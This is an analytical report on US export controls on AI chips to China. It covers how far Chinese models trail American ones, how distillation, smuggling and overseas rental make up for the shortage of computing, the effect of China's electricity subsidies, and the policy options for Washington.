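According to McGuire, the goal of the October 2022 restrictions was to maximize the American lead in AI by hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. That goal combines two aims, slowing the development of China's best models and limiting its total computing power. The controls on chipmaking machines serve a third aim, keeping China from making good chips itself. The Commerce Department officially justified the restrictions with a fourth, denying advanced chips to the Chinese military.

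| Aim | What would defeat it | What cheap power can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow China's best models | Better methods, or enough computing in one laboratory | Very little |
| Limit total computing | More chips, whether domestic, smuggled or rented | Almost nothing while chips are scarce |
| Hold back chipmaking | Domestic memory and lithography | A little, by guaranteeing customers |
| Deny military use | A few thousand good chips, or a model that anyone can download | Nothing |

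The military aim is the hardest to achieve with chip controls. A military laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of users, and its power bill matters little. It can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which become public before users receive them, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The controls can limit how many copies of such a model China runs, but they cannot stop its military from getting one.

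The aims of the controls also conflict. Selling Nvidia's H200 to China could help hold back Chinese chipmaking by taking customers from Huawei, but it would add to China's computing power. Refusing to sell would limit that computing power but could leave more customers to Huawei.

### How far Chinese models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by finding when a public American closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4, and it grows every day until the next Chinese release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which illustrates that access to chips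 is only one of the things that determine how good a model is.

The answer varies a good deal with the test. An analyst who writes as scaling01 compared two indexes for the earlier Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). One comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. The other, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates a model's underlying ability from many tests and takes their difficulty into account. Government testers have made their own comparisons. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to NIST, the agency it belongs to. Britain's AI Security Institute compared hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

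| Chinese model | Test | Lag at release or when tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 months | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
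| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The first three rows show the same model, so most of the difference comes from the choice of test. Chinese laboratories do best on popular tests of programming and agent work, which they can practice for. Kimi K3 did much worse on research-level mathematics, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Cybersecurity is another weak spot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test that included a benchmark of whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on this benchmark, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

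The lag in cybersecurity seems to be shrinking, though. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Across all subjects, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

All these figures leave out models that American companies have not released. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. But scaling01's forecast in July that Chinese models would need until March 2027 to match that model now looks too pessimistic. If Raschka's index is a fair guide, Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently matched it in November, about seven months after the announcement.

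A lag of a few months can matter a lot when progress is fast. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01, so a model five months behind would handle tasks less than half as long as the leading model can.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap between single training runs was even larger. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ or so that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

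A rough calculation shows how long a lag a tenfold gap should cause. McGuire reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year. Suppose that methods also improve enough each year to get the same result from a third of the computing, which is a common rough estimate. The leaders' effective computing then grows 4.2 × 3, or about 12.6-fold, a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing and equally good methods is where the leaders were 11 months earlier:

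> Lag = log(10) ÷ log(4.2 × 3) = 0.91 years

By this formula, halving a laboratory's computing sets it back a little over three months. Chinese laboratories actually lag by about five months on the broader tests, which corresponds to an effective threefold gap in computing. They must therefore be making up a factor of about three in some other way.

Chinese laboratories have partly made up for their shortage of computing with clever methods of their own. DeepSeek made large mixture-of-experts models popular, and Luong attributes such innovations partly to the shortage. Interconnects' blog post *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how that fairly small model matches leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. But Epoch AI doubts that Chinese laboratories find new methods faster than American ones, which can pay for more experiments and more senior researchers. Most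 of the big advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing.

Copying methods takes fewer resources than inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. The formula already accounts for copying because it assumes that Chinese and American companies have equal methods, and American companies can also copy published Chinese methods.

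Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, helps the follower much more than the leader. The follower gets the benefit of expensive research without paying for it. Researchers have transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed by several times, but less than tenfold, which fits the missing factor of three.

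Distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a hard mathematics contest, while a distilled copy with nearly as many active parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse on other tasks, which could explain part of the spread in the table above.

Chinese laboratories also have more computing power than Chinese chip factories can supply. The Institute for Progress estimates that almost half of China's total is rented abroad or smuggled. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that those chips were vital for training Kimi K3. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips are good enough.

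### The routes that are closing

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Washington and American AI companies are now both acting against these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a kind of statistical fingerprint into their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The rule on remote access followed in November.

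DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. By the formula above, that would be like losing half to almost three quarters of their computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

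The nine-month estimate comes from people who want the restrictions eased, and Chinese companies can still, for example, rent through intermediaries or pay for training data. The next few Chinese releases will be a much better test of the controls than the models of 2026, which relied on access that is now going away.

### What more computing would buy

AI companies use most of their computing for experiments rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. MiniMax and Zhipu AI do too, even though they can copy ideas that others have tested. With more computing, a Chinese laboratory could test more ideas at once and at larger scale, which matters because some methods help only in large models. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing is its biggest constraint.

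More computing would also let Chinese companies serve more users and run more agents. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger, though measures of model quality do not capture this advantage. Running more copies also helps research, because a company can use its own models to write code and run experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable but not decisive and expected it to grow.

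Luong argues that the controls don't address another kind of advantage. Chinese companies are putting cheap open models into factories, logistics and robots, and the data they collect there can improve later models. This takes much less computing than training a leading model, so China could plausibly do well in industrial AI whatever happens to its chips. Luong presents this more as a prospect than as a measured result.

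China added 30 to 60 percent of the computing it might have bought in 2026 without the controls. By the formula's rough estimate, a shortfall of that size would delay Chinese laboratories by about two to six months, which would be a large part of their present lag.

The electricity subsidy is worth far less. Halving the power bill at Huawei's Horinger data center would save about 4 to 6.5 percent of its yearly cost. If the operator spent all the savings on more chips and could get them, it would have 4 to 7 percent more computing, which is worth six to ten days.

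### Should the controls stay?

McGuire concludes from Huawei's small output that the export controls work, and he rejects the idea that Huawei's rise justifies loosening them. He sees a large American lead in AI only in computing, and considers China equal or better in data, talent, methods and electricity. He also warns that Chinese companies with enough good chips would build data centers around the world and compete with American cloud providers, which they could not do when he wrote in December 2025.

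His production forecasts have held up reasonably well, but one of his political judgments has not. He thought Beijing's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing has still held back most of those chips. Protecting Chinese chipmakers seems to be a goal in itself.

Jensen Huang thinks the controls give away the Chinese market and help Huawei build a rival to Nvidia. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from about 90 percent before the controls to about 50 percent by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huang fears that developers who leave Nvidia's chips will improve Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's and will not come back. He also told Trump in 2025 that continued sales were necessary for American leadership in AI.

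Nvidia has lost customers in China, though Beijing caused part of that loss. But Huang's claim that China was "very, very close" behind in chips does not fit the evidence, since Nvidia is increasing its lead over Huawei. The loss also does the United States little harm for now. McGuire points out that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so chips that do not go to China are sold elsewhere. Huang's point about the lost market will matter more if chips become plentiful, because Nvidia would then need those customers.

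MERICS sees Beijing's push for domestic chips as a gamble. If Huawei and its suppliers improve quickly, China will have its own supply of computing power. If they don't, Beijing will have slowed its AI companies for nothing.

Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, is more pessimistic about Chinese AI than most American commentators. According to Epoch AI, he said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", although his company's GLM models are among the best evidence that the gap is small. He may have wanted to win support for more computing, but he also knows better than outsiders what his laboratory cannot do.

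McGuire and Huang disagree mostly about how long the contest for AI leadership will last. If the next few years decide it, a delay of several months is valuable enough to justify a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If it goes on for decades, a stronger Huawei looks much more harmful. Neither the chip forecasts nor the model tests can establish which is true.

### The subsidy as a side effect

People who think the controls backfire can point to the electricity subsidy, because Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would have had less reason to pay companies to use Huawei's chips if those companies could have bought Nvidia's best ones. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP news report, cites experts who expect tighter restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's drive to make its own.

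The subsidy gives Huawei information as well as customers. The company has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech software company iFlytek to move their training programs from Nvidia's software to Huawei's and keep them running. This work presumably shows Huawei which parts of its software fail in real use, which it could not easily learn in its own laboratories.

Chinese AI companies pay most of the extra cost of computing on Huawei's chips, since half-price electricity offsets at most about 15 percent of it. They also lose time. ByteDance and Tencent had to maintain two kinds of systems because they planned to run models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether.

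The controls backfire only if they leave the United States worse off than it would have been without them. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei had a first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the American controls on AI chips. China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, but the controls gave Chinese suppliers more customers. So far this has helped Chinese equipment makers more than Huawei, whose AI chips already sell out. Backfiring is therefore more a risk for the 2030s than a present problem, and the subsidy adds little to that risk as long as Chinese companies have no real choice of chips.

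### Policy options and the limits they act on

Washington can't do much about cheap Chinese electricity, and it has little reason to try while chips are the bottleneck. The useful options target chips, memory and chipmaking machines. The table applies the formula to the Institute for Progress's estimate that China had computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026. The figures are national averages, and an individual laboratory could gain or lose much more.

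| Option | Limit it acts on | Computing at stake | Rough effect on China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End overseas rental | Foreign chips in use now | 1.1 million H100e | 1.3 months longer |
| Stop new smuggling | Foreign chips arriving each year | About 550,000 H100e a year | Half a month longer for each year |
| Tighten controls on HBM and machine parts | Chinese chip production | Small before 2028 | Little now, more later |
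| Deliver the 879,000 licensed chips, if all are H200s | Total computing in China | 880,000 H100e | 0.8 months shorter |
| Sell 3 million H200s | Total computing in China | 3 million H100e | 2.4 months shorter |

Closing the overseas rental route has the fastest effect, and it falls on the companies that make China's best models. Moonshot would lose far more than the national average. Closing this route also sends customers to Huawei more directly than the other options do, because a company that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has few alternatives. The November rule depends on data center operators knowing who their actual tenants are, so renting through an intermediary is an obvious way around it.

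Better enforcement against smuggling needs no new limit on what companies may sell, and even supporters of H200 sales can accept it. But it cannot recover the roughly one million H100e of smuggled chips already in China. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act would help only with chips exported after the law takes effect.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and machine parts act on the bottlenecks that electricity cannot relieve. Smuggled HBM goes into only about 5 percent of Huawei's chips this year, but it will matter more once Huawei has used up its foreign stockpile. The machines that CXMT needs to expand matter even more. If CXMT were still making 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, the rate expected for 2026, instead of 100,000, Huawei might make about a third as many chips with Chinese memory that year as Epoch AI forecasts.

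Parts and maintenance may be a better target than new machines, because SMIC and CXMT already own many foreign machines and need to keep them running. Chinese lithography machines depend on foreign components too, including German lenses. But each new restriction gives Chinese factories another reason to buy from domestic suppliers, and such protection has worked best in equipment. These controls also need Dutch, German and Japanese cooperation, which Washington cannot guarantee.

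Supporters of selling older chips hope that H200 sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take business from Huawei. McGuire objects that 3 million H200s, divided among four large Chinese companies, would give each 750,000 in the first year. A company that put all of its chips in one place would have a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest in the world when he wrote.

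The experience of 2026 also weakens the case for sales. Beijing decides how many of the licensed chips enter the country, and it can admit enough to help its best laboratories while keeping the rest of the market for Huawei. The sales would then add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Chinese chipmakers. They could still slow Huawei if Beijing allowed them freely, but its handling of the H200 so far suggests that it won't.
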